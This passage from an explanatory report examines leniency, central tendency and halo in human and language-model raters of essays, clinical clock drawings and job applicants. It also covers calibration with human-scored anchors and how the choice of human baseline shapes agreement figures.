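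A computer program estimates these values by searching for the set of qualities, severities, difficulties and thresholds that makes the actual scores most probable. It can do this with incomplete data as long as the raters overlap. If Xu and Yates both score Ada, and Yates and Zorn both score Ben, the program can compare Xu with Zorn through Yates, even though Xu and Zorn never scored the same person.

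If there is no such chain, the equation can't help. *Leniency of Raters across Time-Points* describes a version by Hung and Wang (2012) that follows workplace raters over time. One rater was always the most severe, and the article concludes that this rater's workers were at a disadvantage and that companies should adjust ratings for severity. This conclusion depends on the article's stated assumption that workers in the different departments were equally good.

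The equation also gives each rater a single severity value that applies to everyone they rate. It has no term for a rater's particular view of one person, so that view appears as a poor fit between the predicted and actual scores.

#### Ten models and two examiners

Jiao, Song and Lee (2025), in *Comparing Human and AI Rater Effects Using the Many-Facet Rasch Model*, applied the method to ten language models and two certified examiners. All twelve scored 120 pieces of writing in Chinese by 30 American college students, from 0 to 6. One of the examiners first gave the models examples and guidance. These are some of the severities for the overall scores:

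| Rater | Severity (logits) |
|---|---|
| Examiner 2 | −0.81 |
| ChatGPT 3.5 | −0.37 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.30 |
| Examiner 1 | −0.20 |
| ChatGPT 4 | +0.02 |
| OpenAI o1 | +0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 | +1.25 |

Gemini 2.0 averaged 2.5 points and Examiner 2 averaged 3.9, so a student's score could differ by almost a point and a half depending on the marker. When the raters scored three separate qualities instead, the two human examiners were the most lenient. Jiao and colleagues measured leniency against the average of the twelve raters, ten of which are models, so dropping Gemini 2.0 would shift the numbers.

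As in Sunkavalli's study, most models marked more harshly than people. The results also show that a comparison with one pair of people depends heavily on the pair. By Sunkavalli's calculation, the models' severities in Jiao's overall scores vary only 1.1 times as much as the examiners'. For the separate qualities, where the same two examiners happened to be almost equally strict, the ratio is 6.3. Much of the 8-to-15-fold difference in Sunkavalli's study may therefore come from its four pairs being unusually well matched.

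Jiao and colleagues saw no clear central tendency in the models and a slight one in the examiners. Their evidence is a fit statistic with an expected value of 1, which was about 0.6 for both examiners' overall scores. A low value means that a rater's scores vary less than the equation predicts. This can happen because the scores crowd at the middle of the scale, or because they happen to fall very close to the predictions. The sample was also small, at 30 students.

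### Crowding at the middle

Crowding does appear in larger studies. In Corsi and colleagues' study of 761 assignments, the standard deviation of the models' marks was only 0.46 to 0.83 times that of the human marks. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash all pulled marks towards about 61 out of 100. Their average mark was 11.6 higher than the universities' for work the universities had marked below 50, and 11.9 lower for work with a First, the top class of degree (70 or more). Each model was also slightly severe at every university, by 1 to 4 marks.

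#### A pattern that appears without any fault

The errors at the two ends look worse than they are, because of regression to the mean. Suppose two markers use the same range of marks, and their marks correlate at 0.6. If one puts a group of essays 20 points above average, the other will put those essays only 12 points above average (0.6 × 20), because some of them were lucky with the first marker. This makes the second marker seem to avoid high marks, but the first would seem to avoid them just as much if we started with the essays the second marked highest.

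For Corsi's models, a 10-point difference between two human marks corresponded to a difference of 2.5 to 3 points between the model's marks, a slope of 0.25 to 0.3. The slope is the correlation between model and human marks multiplied by the ratio of the model's spread to the human spread. For Gemini at Cambridge, it is roughly 0.58 × 0.46 = 0.27. With the same correlation, the slope would still have been only 0.58 if Gemini's marks had been as spread out as the human marks.

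The ratio of spreads is better evidence of crowding, but it is also flawed because human markers' errors widen the spread of their marks. If the reliability of those marks is 0.6, the spread of true quality is only √0.6, or 0.77, of the spread of the marks. A ratio of 0.83 would then indicate no crowding, but 0.46 is far enough below 0.77 that it still would.

Sunkavalli found the same pattern in the Portuguese essays, where the models scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human reference and the strongest fifth 216 below it. To rule out regression to the mean, Sunkavalli sorted the English essays by the first trained rater's scores and compared the models' scores with the second rater's, since chance errors in the first rater's scores should not recur in the second's. The crowding remained in two of the four sets of essays, disappeared in the third and reversed in the fourth, so it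 is real but depends on the task.

#### Clock drawings

Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, studied a medical test in which older people draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Clinicians score the drawing from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and low scores can be a sign of dementia. The researchers gave 597 drawings, about 100 at each level, to four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

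GPT-5 did best, with 92% of its scores within one point of the clinicians'. But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that deserved a 5. The within-one-point measure counts these errors as agreement. They matter most at the bottom of the scale, where the patients need help.

Errors at the ends of the scale can only go toward the middle, because nobody can score a drawing below 0 or above 5, so it is fair to compare GPT-5 with another imperfect rater. Zhang and colleagues had trained an ordinary image-recognition program on scored drawings, and 25.6% of its scores were wrong in the direction of the middle, compared with 34.0% of GPT-5's. The slopes of their scores differed by only 0.05. GPT-5 crowds the middle more than the program does, but by much less than the errors at the two ends suggest.

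Zhang and colleagues also noticed that GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 of the drawings that deserved a 4 but to only 22 of those that deserved a 5. GPT-5 apparently couldn't tell the top two levels apart. The researchers instead take these counts as proof that the model can award a 5 but tends not to. However, a rater who could recognise the best drawings but rarely gave a 5 would still give most of its 5s to those drawings.

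### Why people and models do it

Some human leniency is deliberate. In the bonus experiment, supervisors with identical information gave almost 10 points more when the worker's pay depended on the rating, which directly supports Murphy's argument that supervisors have reasons to inflate ratings. GPT-5-mini's ratings did not rise, but Kusterer and Sliwka mentioned the payment in only a single sentence, which is much weaker pressure than a good employee threatening to leave.

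It is less certain why models are lenient and crowd their ratings. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models pick up both habits from text. People write mostly positively about business leaders and colleagues and avoid extreme criticism, so a model with no other standard does the same. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is a later stage of training, in which developers adjust a model to produce answers that people prefer. If those people avoided extreme ratings, the model may have learned to avoid them too. Neither group tested its explanation.

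Most models marked essays more harshly than people did, so positive training text can't fully explain how they rate. The kind of text may matter, because teachers' comments on essays are full of corrections, while articles about chief executives often aren't. That would not explain why Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points harsher than Sonnet 4.5, unless the two learned from very different text. Later training seems a likelier cause, but nobody outside the company can check.

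The influence of the prompt is much better established, because researchers have changed the prompt and kept everything else the same. Rating applications in groups of five instead of one at a time lowered the average rating by up to half a point. Zhang and colleagues removed all medical language from their prompt to test whether that language was making GPT-5 cautious. Crowding at the middle of the scale got worse, and the share of top drawings that received a 5 fell from 22% to 5%.

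### Remedies

#### Changing the prompt

Rating people together widened the spread of scores in both of Rilke and Sliwka's tests of this method, but reduced leniency only for the job applications. One drawback, which they don't discuss, is that a candidate's score may depend on who else is in the group, so an average applicant could score higher in a weak group. Rating each person in several random groups and averaging the results would reduce this effect.

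In the study by Corsi and colleagues, telling the models how common each grade should be brought Claude's and Gemini's marks about half a mark closer to the human ones. It made no difference to GPT-5.4's accuracy and lowered GPT-5.4's marks, which were already too low, by another 0.9. Warning the models that they tend to crowd marks in the middle of the scale improved none of them and made Claude slightly worse.

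Scored examples help more. When Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5 thirty drawings with their correct scores, five for each level, the share of top drawings it recognised rose from 22% to 52%. The share of bottom drawings it recognised rose only from 35% to 41%.

#### Anchoring to human scores

Anchor calibration corrects a model's scores without changing the model. The employer has people score a sample, called the anchors, and runs the model on the same sample. If the model's scores average 60 points lower than the people's, the employer adds 60 points to all the model's later scores.

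With Sunkavalli's models, this reduced the typical error on new essays from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. The gains level off quickly because the error with *n* anchors is about *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*), where *s* is the error that would remain with unlimited anchors. Setting *s* to 159 reproduces all three results. Those 159 points are disagreements about particular essays, which no constant can remove.

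A small sample is still risky, because an error in the constant shifts every score by the same amount. That error would typically be about 50 points with 10 anchors (159 ÷ √10) and 16 with 100. The error matters most for scores near a pass mark. After correction with 100 anchors, the share of all essays that Nova Lite wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%, but it also wrongly passed 16%, so more than a quarter of its decisions were still wrong, judged by the websites' scores.

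*Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) similarly reports that 100 anchors were enough to reduce a lenient offset from 0.71 points to less than 0.08. The reference scores came from another model, GPT-4, so the result shows that the arithmetic works but doesn't show that the corrected scores match people's.

To correct crowding, the employer has to stretch the scores away from the middle, because adding a constant leaves them just as close together. Stretching also enlarges the errors. Corsi and colleagues had to multiply the distances from the middle by 1.4 to 2.1, depending on the university. For Claude, adding 3.9 marks reduced the average error from 7.4 to 6.7, but also stretching the marks to the human range raised it to 7.6, which is worse than no correction. The stretched marks scored higher on a common measure of agreement that penalises a narrow range, so a vendor could truthfully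 advertise an improvement even though the typical student's mark had become less accurate.

Stretching also requires more anchors because it needs a second number from the same sample. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that rescaling with fewer than about 40 anchors gave no reliable benefit, and that putting the same human-scored examples into the prompt worked better. In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) recommend a set of 32, but they chose theirs carefully from a large collection and aimed only to give different models' scores for conversations the same average and spread.

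Adding a constant to the models' scores and stretching their scales brought the score distributions closer together even for a new kind of conversation, where the average distance between them fell from 1.44 to 0.29. The models were still poor judges of those conversations. People agreed with one another 84% of the time about which of two callers' agents had done the task better. Picking the shorter call matched people's choices 65% of the time, and no model did better than that. The corrections can't improve a bad ranking because they never change the order of the scores.

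Anchor scores also include the errors of whoever assigned them, so a company that uses last year's appraisals as anchors will build its supervisors' leniency into the corrected scores.

#### Checking after every update

A correction for one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Sunkavalli proposes keeping a fixed set of essays and having both versions score them. Comparing the two scores for each essay removes the effect of differences between essays, so a small set is enough to detect a large shift. Twenty essays had at least an 86% chance of revealing each of the four larger shifts in the table of versions. Detecting the 19-point shift in Claude Opus would have required about 100 essays.

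Once a check reveals a shift, the employer has to calibrate the new version separately. Sunkavalli simulated this calibration for the change from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6, using 100 anchors. On average, it removed the false decline of 133 points, and the remaining error was within 13 points in either direction in 95% of simulated cases.

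## Halo in human and AI ratings

Under the halo effect, a rater with a good general impression of someone tends to score that person high on every quality, including those in which the person is ordinary.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in *A constant error in psychological ratings* (1920), a study of ratings in the American army. In one set of ratings, a single judge scored 137 aviation cadets. According to *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook by Bingham and Freyd, the judge's scores for intelligence correlated at 0.58 with those for leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character. Three other raters' scores for physique correlated on average at 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character. Thorndike considered such correlations "too high and too even", as quoted in the Wikipedia article *Halo effect*.

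The evenness is the more suspicious of the two. Fit cadets might make somewhat better leaders, but there is no obvious reason for physique to correlate with intelligence and character to nearly the same degree. A general impression of each cadet that influenced every score would produce that pattern.

### True and illusory halo

Good qualities often go together. An employee who cares about the work may plan well and explain things clearly, and a supervisor who gives that employee high scores for both is right. Psychologists call this real link between qualities true halo. Illusory halo, or halo error, is the extra link that the rater's general impression adds to the scores.

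In this invented example, a supervisor scores four employees on planning and then on communication:

| | Supervisor's scores | True scores if the supervisor is accurate | True scores if impressions distort the ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 8, 8 | 8, 8 | 6, 6 |
| Ben | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | 6, 4 |
| Cleo | 4, 6 | 4, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Eve | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Correlation between planning and communication | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

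In the last column, planning and communication are unrelated. The supervisor likes Ada and has added 2 points to both her scores and taken 2 points off both of Eve's. The supervisor's form is the same either way, so we can't tell from the correlation of 0.80 whether the halo is true or illusory.

Knowing how closely the qualities are really linked wouldn't reveal the halo error either. In *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, Solomonson and Lance (1997) found no relationship between the strength of the real links and the size of the error.

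Other measures of halo have the same weakness, and they can also contradict one another. *Rating the Ratings* (Saal, Downey and Lahey, 1980) describes a study in which police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of form. The first form showed less halo when measured by the correlations between qualities, but the second showed less when measured by the spread of each officer's scores across qualities or by the size of the rater-by-ratee effect. A fourth measure, based on the number of separate factors in the scores, showed no difference. The spread is especially easy to misread, because an officer who is good at everything should get similar scores on everything.

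Saal and colleagues also cite Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 distinction between weak and strong halo. In weak halo, the rater uses a general impression to fill gaps in the evidence or interpret ambiguous evidence. In strong halo, the impression changes the rater's judgment of a particular quality even though the rater has enough evidence to judge that quality separately. Only an experiment can demonstrate strong halo, because the researcher has to change the impression while keeping the evidence the same.

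### The general factor in job ratings

Viswesvaran, Schmidt and Ones (2005), in *Is there a general factor in ratings of job performance?*, pooled 90 years of studies that reported correlations between different aspects of performance. After they corrected for halo and three other sources of error, a single general factor (whatever all the aspects have in common) still accounted for 60% of the remaining variation.

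They also estimated that halo inflated the correlations by 33% in supervisors' ratings and by 63% in peers' ratings. If two aspects of performance really correlated at 0.50, they would correlate at about 0.67 in a supervisor's ratings and 0.82 in a peer's. By these estimates, halo error is large, but most of the overlap between ratings of different qualities is real.

The 60% is close to the result from Scullen and colleagues when both are calculated the same way. In their study, general performance accounted for 13% of all the variation in ratings in one sample and 14% in the other, but a large part of that variation came from the rater. If we count only the variation from general performance and from performance on particular qualities, the general share is 62% (13 out of 21) in the first sample and 56% (14 out of 25) in the second. The same calculation for the other studies in that comparison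 gives anything from a third to more than nine-tenths, so the close match is partly luck.

One way to remove a supervisor's private impression is to take the two scores from different raters, for example one rater's score for planning and another's for communication. In the Benchmarks ratings that Hoffman and colleagues analysed, this lowers the correlation between two qualities from 0.81 to 0.15. But 0.15 underestimates the real link, because two raters' scores for the *same* quality correlated at only 0.21. Dividing 0.15 by 0.21 corrects for this and gives about 0.71, so most of the original correlation remains without the private impression.

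This method assumes that whatever one rater doesn't share with others is error, an assumption Murphy and DeShon disputed. It also treats anything the raters share as real. If two supervisors have heard that Ada is brilliant, her reputation may raise all the scores they give her, and the method will count this as true halo. Shared impressions also make raters look more reliable. Saal and colleagues cite evidence from Borman (1975) that raters agreed less with one another after they were successfully trained to avoid halo.

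Viswesvaran and Ones, in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, acknowledge that psychologists disagree about what the general factor means and where it comes from. They conclude only that individual raters' halo can't explain all of it.

### Adding irrelevant information

Kim, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Blinded by Context*, tested whether adding irrelevant information to a job application changes the scores language models give it. They had GPT-4o write weak and middling résumés for three jobs at an invented technology company, with made-up employers and universities so that a famous name couldn't influence the scores. The models answered ten questions rating each applicant's education, skills, experience and personal qualities, and the researchers added up the ratings.

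The models then rated the same résumés with extra material. Some versions included one of 200 short texts about hobbies such as hiking or baking. Others included one of 3,000 artificial social media pictures, which showed the same faces in different settings, such as a portrait studio or a kitchen. Eight models rated the résumés with texts, and eight rated those with pictures.

Pictures generally changed the scores more than texts did. Reading about a hobby changed most models' totals by less than a point, but Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, lowered its total for every hobby, including by 4.7 points for baking. LLaVA-OneVision 72B raised its total by 3.5 to 5.7 points for every kind of picture.

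Only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini took part in both tests. Averaging the published changes for these two models shows that the content of the picture mattered too:

| Average change in total score | Texts about hobbies | Pictures of hobbies | Portraits and pictures of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.2 | +0.2 | +1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.1 | +0.8 | +2.1 |

GPT-4o responded no more strongly to pictures of hobbies than to descriptions of them. It responded more strongly to professional-looking pictures, some of which showed the applicant giving a presentation or standing at a whiteboard. A picture like that isn't evidence of skill, but it is less clearly irrelevant than a picture of a hobby such as jigsaw puzzles.

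Even a snowboarding picture raised LLaVA-OneVision 72B's total by 3.5 points, so much of the model's response was to having any picture at all. All the faces were deliberately attractive, and the experiment had no blank or neutral picture for comparison, so we can't separate the effect of an attractive face from the effect of adding an image.

#### The mediation test

Kim and colleagues did not count every change in score as halo. They asked each model to explain its ratings, and a program measured how far each clause of the explanation was from anything in the résumé. The average distance was the model's "irrelevance score". A change counted as halo only if it met three conditions:

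1. The extra material significantly changed the total score.
2. It also changed the irrelevance score, which in turn predicted the total.
3. After allowing for the irrelevance score, the extra material had no significant effect of its own.

Statisticians call this pattern complete mediation. It is a poor test for halo. If a model raises a score because of a photograph but mentions only the résumé in its explanation, the irrelevance score won't change and the test will miss the effect. The third condition also treats a non-significant direct effect as zero. With more data, a small direct effect would become significant, and the same behaviour would no longer count as halo.

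A picture taken in a lobby raised GPT-4o-mini's total by 2.6 points and InternVL2.5 8B's by 0.5, but oddly, only the smaller change counted as halo. For Llama 3.1 70B, the paper's text reports complete mediation for all twenty hobbies, while its chart marks it for only three.

Halo in Thorndike's sense requires an impression to spread across separate qualities, so the breakdown by type of question is better evidence of it than a change in the total. Irrelevant texts tended to affect ratings of education least, and ratings of experience and communication more. The résumé stated the applicant's education plainly but left more room for interpretation about communication, so this looks like weak halo. LLaVA-OneVision 72B also gave higher education ratings when given a picture, which is closer to strong halo.

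All the models in the experiment date from 2024 or early 2025, so the size of the changes is a poor guide to current ones. No people rated the same applications either, so the experiment can't show whether the models were more or less susceptible than recruiters. (A later section covers a different manipulation of halo, by Li, Zhou and Xu.)

### Measuring leftover correlation

Researchers can also look for halo without adding anything to the material. Sunkavalli used the many-facet Rasch model to predict every sub-score from the essay's quality, the rater's severity and the competency's difficulty. The residual is the actual sub-score minus the predicted one. If the model predicts 120 points for both grammar and argument, and a rater gives the essay 160 for both, both residuals are +40. When a rater's residuals often rise and fall together like this, they are correlated, and Sunkavalli uses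 the average correlation as a measure of halo.

This removes the overlap caused by some essays being better than others. But the residuals still include each rater's view of each essay, so they also rise together when a rater rightly sees more merit in an essay than the other raters do.

#### A result that reversed

Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that language models had more halo than trained human raters. The models' leftover correlation averaged 0.26 on the Portuguese essays, with individual models ranging from 0.15 to 0.49. The trained raters' average was 0.15. Sunkavalli had decided in advance to count a gap of more than 0.10 as a difference, and the gap exceeded that threshold by less than 0.02.

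However, the people had scored different essays, in English, on different qualities. Their average also combined one set of essays with almost no leftover correlation and another with 0.26. After an outside reviewer questioned the comparison, Sunkavalli had 11 models score the same 700 English essays on the same qualities as the people. The direction reversed:

| Leftover correlation | Models | Trained people |
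|---|---|---|
| Different essays | 0.26 (average) | 0.15 (average) |
| Same essays, set 7 | 0.19 (median) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, set 8 | 0.37 (median) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater on either set, and on set 7 none showed more than the less halo-prone rater.

The human raters' scores were the same in both analyses, but their residual correlations rose from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59. This is probably because the Rasch model estimates an essay's quality from whichever raters are in the analysis.

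Suppose two people both think an essay is 2 points better on every quality than 11 models do. If we analyse the people alone, the essay's estimated quality rises to match their scores, and they have no residuals. If we analyse all thirteen raters together and use their average as the estimate, it is only 0.3 points above the models' scores. Each person is now 1.7 points too high on every quality, while each model is only 0.3 too low. The people seem to have much more halo, although they may simply have been right about the essay. (The Rasch model doesn't take a plain average, but it is open to the same effect.)

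The planned comparison therefore probably favoured the people, because it analysed their English scores without any models, whereas the models probably had the advantage in the same-essay check because they outnumbered the people. A fairer test would use equal numbers of each, or have a separate group of experts judge the essays' quality.

Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved and points out another weakness, which is that the check took place only after the first result was known. A result in the models' favour might never have prompted a check.

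### Telling strengths from weaknesses

A rater with strong halo will have trouble noticing that a good writer's argument is poorly organised. Bannò, Knill and Gales (2026), in *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment*, tested the ability to notice such weaknesses with 140 English essays, nearly all by Asian learners. Eighty trained raters had given each essay an overall score and then scored ten separate qualities. The researchers kept the 12 most consistent raters and combined their scores, adjusted for each rater's severity, into reference scores.

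They first showed why correlations with human sub-scores can mislead. The table compares how well GPT-4.1 and a single human rater matched the reference scores for three qualities. In each case, the rater gave either a score for that quality or only an overall score:

| Correlation with the reference score for | GPT-4.1, that quality | GPT-4.1, overall | One person, that quality | One person, overall |
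|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity of language | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Logic | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Willingness to communicate | 0.34 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

The overall score was always the better predictor, even of the specific quality, because the reference scores for these qualities correlate at 0.98 or more with the reference score for the whole essay. Some of that may be true halo, but the human raters had to give the overall score first, which may have encouraged them to fit the other scores to it. A vendor whose model gave every quality the same score as the whole essay could therefore report excellent correlations for all of them.

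Bannò and colleagues then compared each writer's qualities with that writer's average, and asked whether raters could find the unusually weak and strong ones. They scored raters from 0 to 100 on a measure that penalises false alarms more than misses. A rater who labelled every quality weak, or every quality strong, would score about 12.

| | Finding weaknesses | Finding strengths |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 31 | 35 |
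| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 31 | 36 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 28 | 32 |

Bannò and colleagues conclude that models tend to be better at finding weaknesses and people at finding strengths. The averages only weakly support this, since just one of the three models beat the person at finding weaknesses, and Llama was slightly better than the person at finding strengths. Two people together did better on average than any of the models. All the raters could separate the qualities to some extent, but none did it well.

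*DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer difference between people and a model, though for a different kind of material. Three researchers rated 200 comments that AI tutors had written on student assignments. Several of their scores for different qualities correlated positively, a pattern Qian and colleagues link to halo. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 100 of the human ratings then scored 2,000 comments, and most pairs of qualities had correlations near zero.

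The two sets of comments were different, so this isn't a direct comparison. The model also gave nearly all the comments very high scores for content, and correlations tend to shrink when scores barely vary, as with the ten similar interview answers. A correlation near zero is only right if the qualities are unrelated. If specific comments also tend to be better aligned with the assignment's goals, a rater who finds no link between the two is missing true halo.

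### Whether AI evaluators have more halo than people

The studies do not show that AI evaluators have more halo than people, but it would be premature to conclude that they have less. The best available comparison, in which people and models rated the same essays on the same qualities, found less halo in most of the models, but its method probably favoured them. Qian and colleagues' results also suggest less halo in the model, but they have their own problems.

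The evidence that halo differs between models is better. On the same Portuguese essays, in a single analysis, Nova 2 Lite's leftover correlation was 0.49 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 0.15. An employer's choice of model may therefore matter more than whether the average model has more halo than the average person.

### Scoring each quality separately

A language model usually gives all its sub-scores in one answer, and it predicts each score partly from the ones it has already written. A high score for grammar can therefore make a high score for argument more likely. An employer can prevent this by requesting each score in a separate call that does not include the others.

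Sunkavalli tried this with six cheaper models on 125 of the Portuguese essays. The median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six models. Some halo can remain because the model still reads the whole essay each time, so good grammar may influence its score for the argument.

The drop doesn't prove that the sub-scores became more accurate, because adding a different random number to each one would also lower the correlation between them. To check their accuracy, an employer would need essays with known strengths and weaknesses, or at least a test like Bannò and colleagues' comparison within each writer. Their models had difficulty distinguishing a writer's strong qualities from the weak ones, even though they already scored each quality separately.

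In 1956, Johnson and Vidulich reported a similar effect in people. Raters who judged everyone on one trait each day showed less halo than raters who judged one person on every trait each day. A single experiment is weak evidence, and few managers would spread their appraisals over a week to reduce halo.

Scoring each quality separately is much easier with software. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, made this the standard method for the language models in their study, partly to avoid halo. It multiplies the number of calls by the number of qualities, but they found that the cost rises by much less. Their main conclusions about the judges' accuracy stayed the same when the models scored whole rubrics at once. An employer who needs only a total score may therefore gain little from separate calls. Separate calls are more useful when the sub-scores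 matter, for example when a manager uses them to decide what training someone needs.

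## Which human standard an AI evaluator should be compared with

The studies above compared AI scores with university marks, clinicians' scores, pairs of trained raters and, in one case, a count of correctly typed images. An AI evaluator can do well against one baseline and badly against another, so an employer needs to know the purpose of the comparison before choosing a baseline.

| Baseline | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
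|---|---|---|
| One rater's scores | The AI can predict that rater | Whether the rater is right |
| Agreement between two raters | The AI agrees with a person about as well as another person does | Whether any of them is right |
| The average of a panel | The AI can predict what raters have in common | Whether the raters share a bias |
| Expert consensus | The AI agrees with people who know the work well | Whether other experts would agree with them |
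| An outcome, such as output or sales | The AI can predict something that no rater decided | Whether the outcome covers the whole job |

### One rater, and the ceiling on agreement

One rater's scores are the right baseline if the employer wants to predict how that rater would score people. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* points out that the owner of a small firm may care more about which applicants they would rate highly than about what supervisors think on average.

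Most employers want a score that any competent supervisor could accept. One supervisor's ratings are a flawed baseline for such a score because they also reflect that supervisor's leniency, particular views and chance. Even an AI that perfectly measured what different supervisors' ratings have in common would not fully match one supervisor's ratings.

The highest correlation such an AI could reach is:

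ceiling = √reliability

The ceiling is the square root of the reliability because a sum correlates with one of its unrelated parts at the square root of that part's share of the variation. If two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.52, the part they share supplies 52% of the variation, and the ceiling is √0.52 = 0.72. With a reliability of 0.65, the ceiling is 0.81.

Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, generated true scores for 10,000 simulated responses, then added random errors of different sizes to create 200 simulated human raters and 25 simulated scoring programs. The best programs correlated with the true scores at 1.00, but they correlated at only 0.80 with raters who agreed with one another at 0.65, which is almost exactly what the formula predicts.

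### An AI that correlates at 0.60 with one supervisor

Suppose an AI evaluator's scores correlate at 0.60 with one supervisor's ratings. To estimate its correlation with the shared part, we divide by the ceiling:

0.60 ÷ 0.72 = 0.83

A second supervisor's ratings correlate with the first's at 0.52, so their estimated correlation with the shared part is 0.52 ÷ 0.72 = 0.72. By this estimate, the AI's scores track the shared part more closely than a second supervisor's ratings would. If we picked two employees at random and the scores followed a bell curve, the second supervisor would put them in the wrong order on the shared part about 24% of the time, and the AI about 19%.

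The result depends on which reliability we use. These are the estimates for the same AI with four of the published figures, including those for different types of job from *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*:

| Reliability of one supervisor's ratings | Second supervisor's correlation with the shared part | AI's correlation with the shared part |
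|---|---|---|
| 0.52 (classic figure) | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 0.57 (managers) | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.65 (all jobs, newer figure) | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 0.68 (employees who aren't managers) | 0.82 | 0.73 |

The AI beats a second supervisor in the top two rows, where 0.60 is more than 0.52 and 0.57, and loses in the bottom two, where 0.60 is less than 0.65 and 0.68. We can see this without the formula. The formula adds an estimate of how good the AI and the second supervisor each are, and that estimate makes the AI look better the less the supervisors agree.

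Sample size matters too. If the 0.60 came from only 50 employees, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.75, so the AI might be much worse than a second supervisor.

Loukina and colleagues show that a program's lead over human raters can be misleading. One of their programs correlated at 0.69 with the average of two raters who agreed with each other at 0.40, and at 0.86 with the average of two who agreed at 0.80. The program's scores were identical in both cases, but its lead over the raters' own agreement was 0.29 in the first and 0.06 in the second. When the researchers ranked programs by this lead, some nearly perfect ones came below mediocre ones because the programs were compared with different raters.

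They also ask whether a program that beats human agreement of 0.40 on one set of work is better than one that just misses human agreement of 0.90 on another. With invented correlations of 0.42 and 0.88, the formula gives 0.42 ÷ √0.40 = 0.66 for the first program and 0.88 ÷ √0.90 = 0.93 for the second. The second program is much better, even though it failed to match people.

#### What the corrected figure means

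Dividing by the ceiling estimates how well the AI predicts the average rating from an unlimited number of similar supervisors. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* stresses that this differs from predicting how well people do their jobs.

The same article proposes a much lower ceiling for selection tests. Applicants usually take a test before they meet their future supervisor, so the test can't predict how that supervisor will get on with them. The article estimates that only about 25% of the variation in ratings comes from the person rated, and that four common selection methods together explain 16%. That is about two-thirds of what the tests could explain under this ceiling, but less than a third under the 52% ceiling. Anyone selling an AI interviewer could report the same result either way.

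### Errors that the AI shares with the supervisor

The estimate of 0.83 assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the supervisor's private views. This is plausible if the AI scores a work sample that the supervisor has never discussed with anyone, but false if the AI learned from that supervisor's ratings or reads them before scoring.

Psychologists check a score against a standard called the criterion. Criterion contamination occurs when something other than performance affects the criterion. The problem here is closely related, because the AI's score and the criterion have a common source.

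A program that returns the supervisor's previous rating would be an extreme case. Supervisors' repeated ratings correlate at about 0.81, so the program's output would correlate with the supervisor's new rating at about 0.81. Dividing by 0.72 gives 1.12, which is impossible for a correlation. The program adds no information to the supervisor's earlier rating, and its real correlation with the shared part is about 0.72.

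A result above 1 at least warns the employer that something is wrong, but often there is no such warning. Suppose an AI reads the supervisor's notes and produces a noisy imitation of the rating, which correlates with the original at 0.60. Its correlation with the shared part is then 0.60 × 0.72 = 0.43, about half of what the formula would suggest:

| | AI that judges the work independently | AI that imitates the supervisor |
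|---|---|---|
| Correlation with that supervisor | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Correlation with the shared part | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Correlation with another supervisor | 0.60 | 0.31 |

An employer can distinguish the two by comparing the AI with another supervisor, as long as the AI has never had access to that supervisor's ratings or notes.

Training on past ratings can cause the same problem less visibly. If the head of sales is lenient, a model may learn that sales staff get high scores. It will then predict the head of sales's ratings of new employees well, partly by reproducing the leniency. Testing the model on new employees won't reveal this if the same supervisors rated them, so the test needs new supervisors as well.

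Random mistakes in the training ratings do less harm than systematic ones, such as a supervisor's leniency. Loukina and colleagues cite studies in which programs trained on noisy scores did as well as programs trained on clean ones. The mistakes in those noisy scores were close to random.

The AI's rating can also influence the supervisor's. A supervisor who sees the AI's 8 before filling in the form may write 8 too, which raises agreement without improving either judgment. Supervisors should therefore record their ratings before they see the AI's. At the food company Wonder, an AI combines colleagues' scores into a recommendation. Because the recommendation is based on those scores, agreement between it and the colleagues would be weak evidence that either is right.

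Comparing an AI with new supervisors doesn't solve every problem, because they may share the old ones' prejudices. If most supervisors underrate part-time staff, an AI that has learned to do the same will agree with a supervisor it has never encountered. The ceiling formula counts a shared prejudice as part of what the AI should predict.

### Panels of raters

Averaging several supervisors' ratings cancels out some of their private views. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters, where *r* is the reliability of one:

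reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

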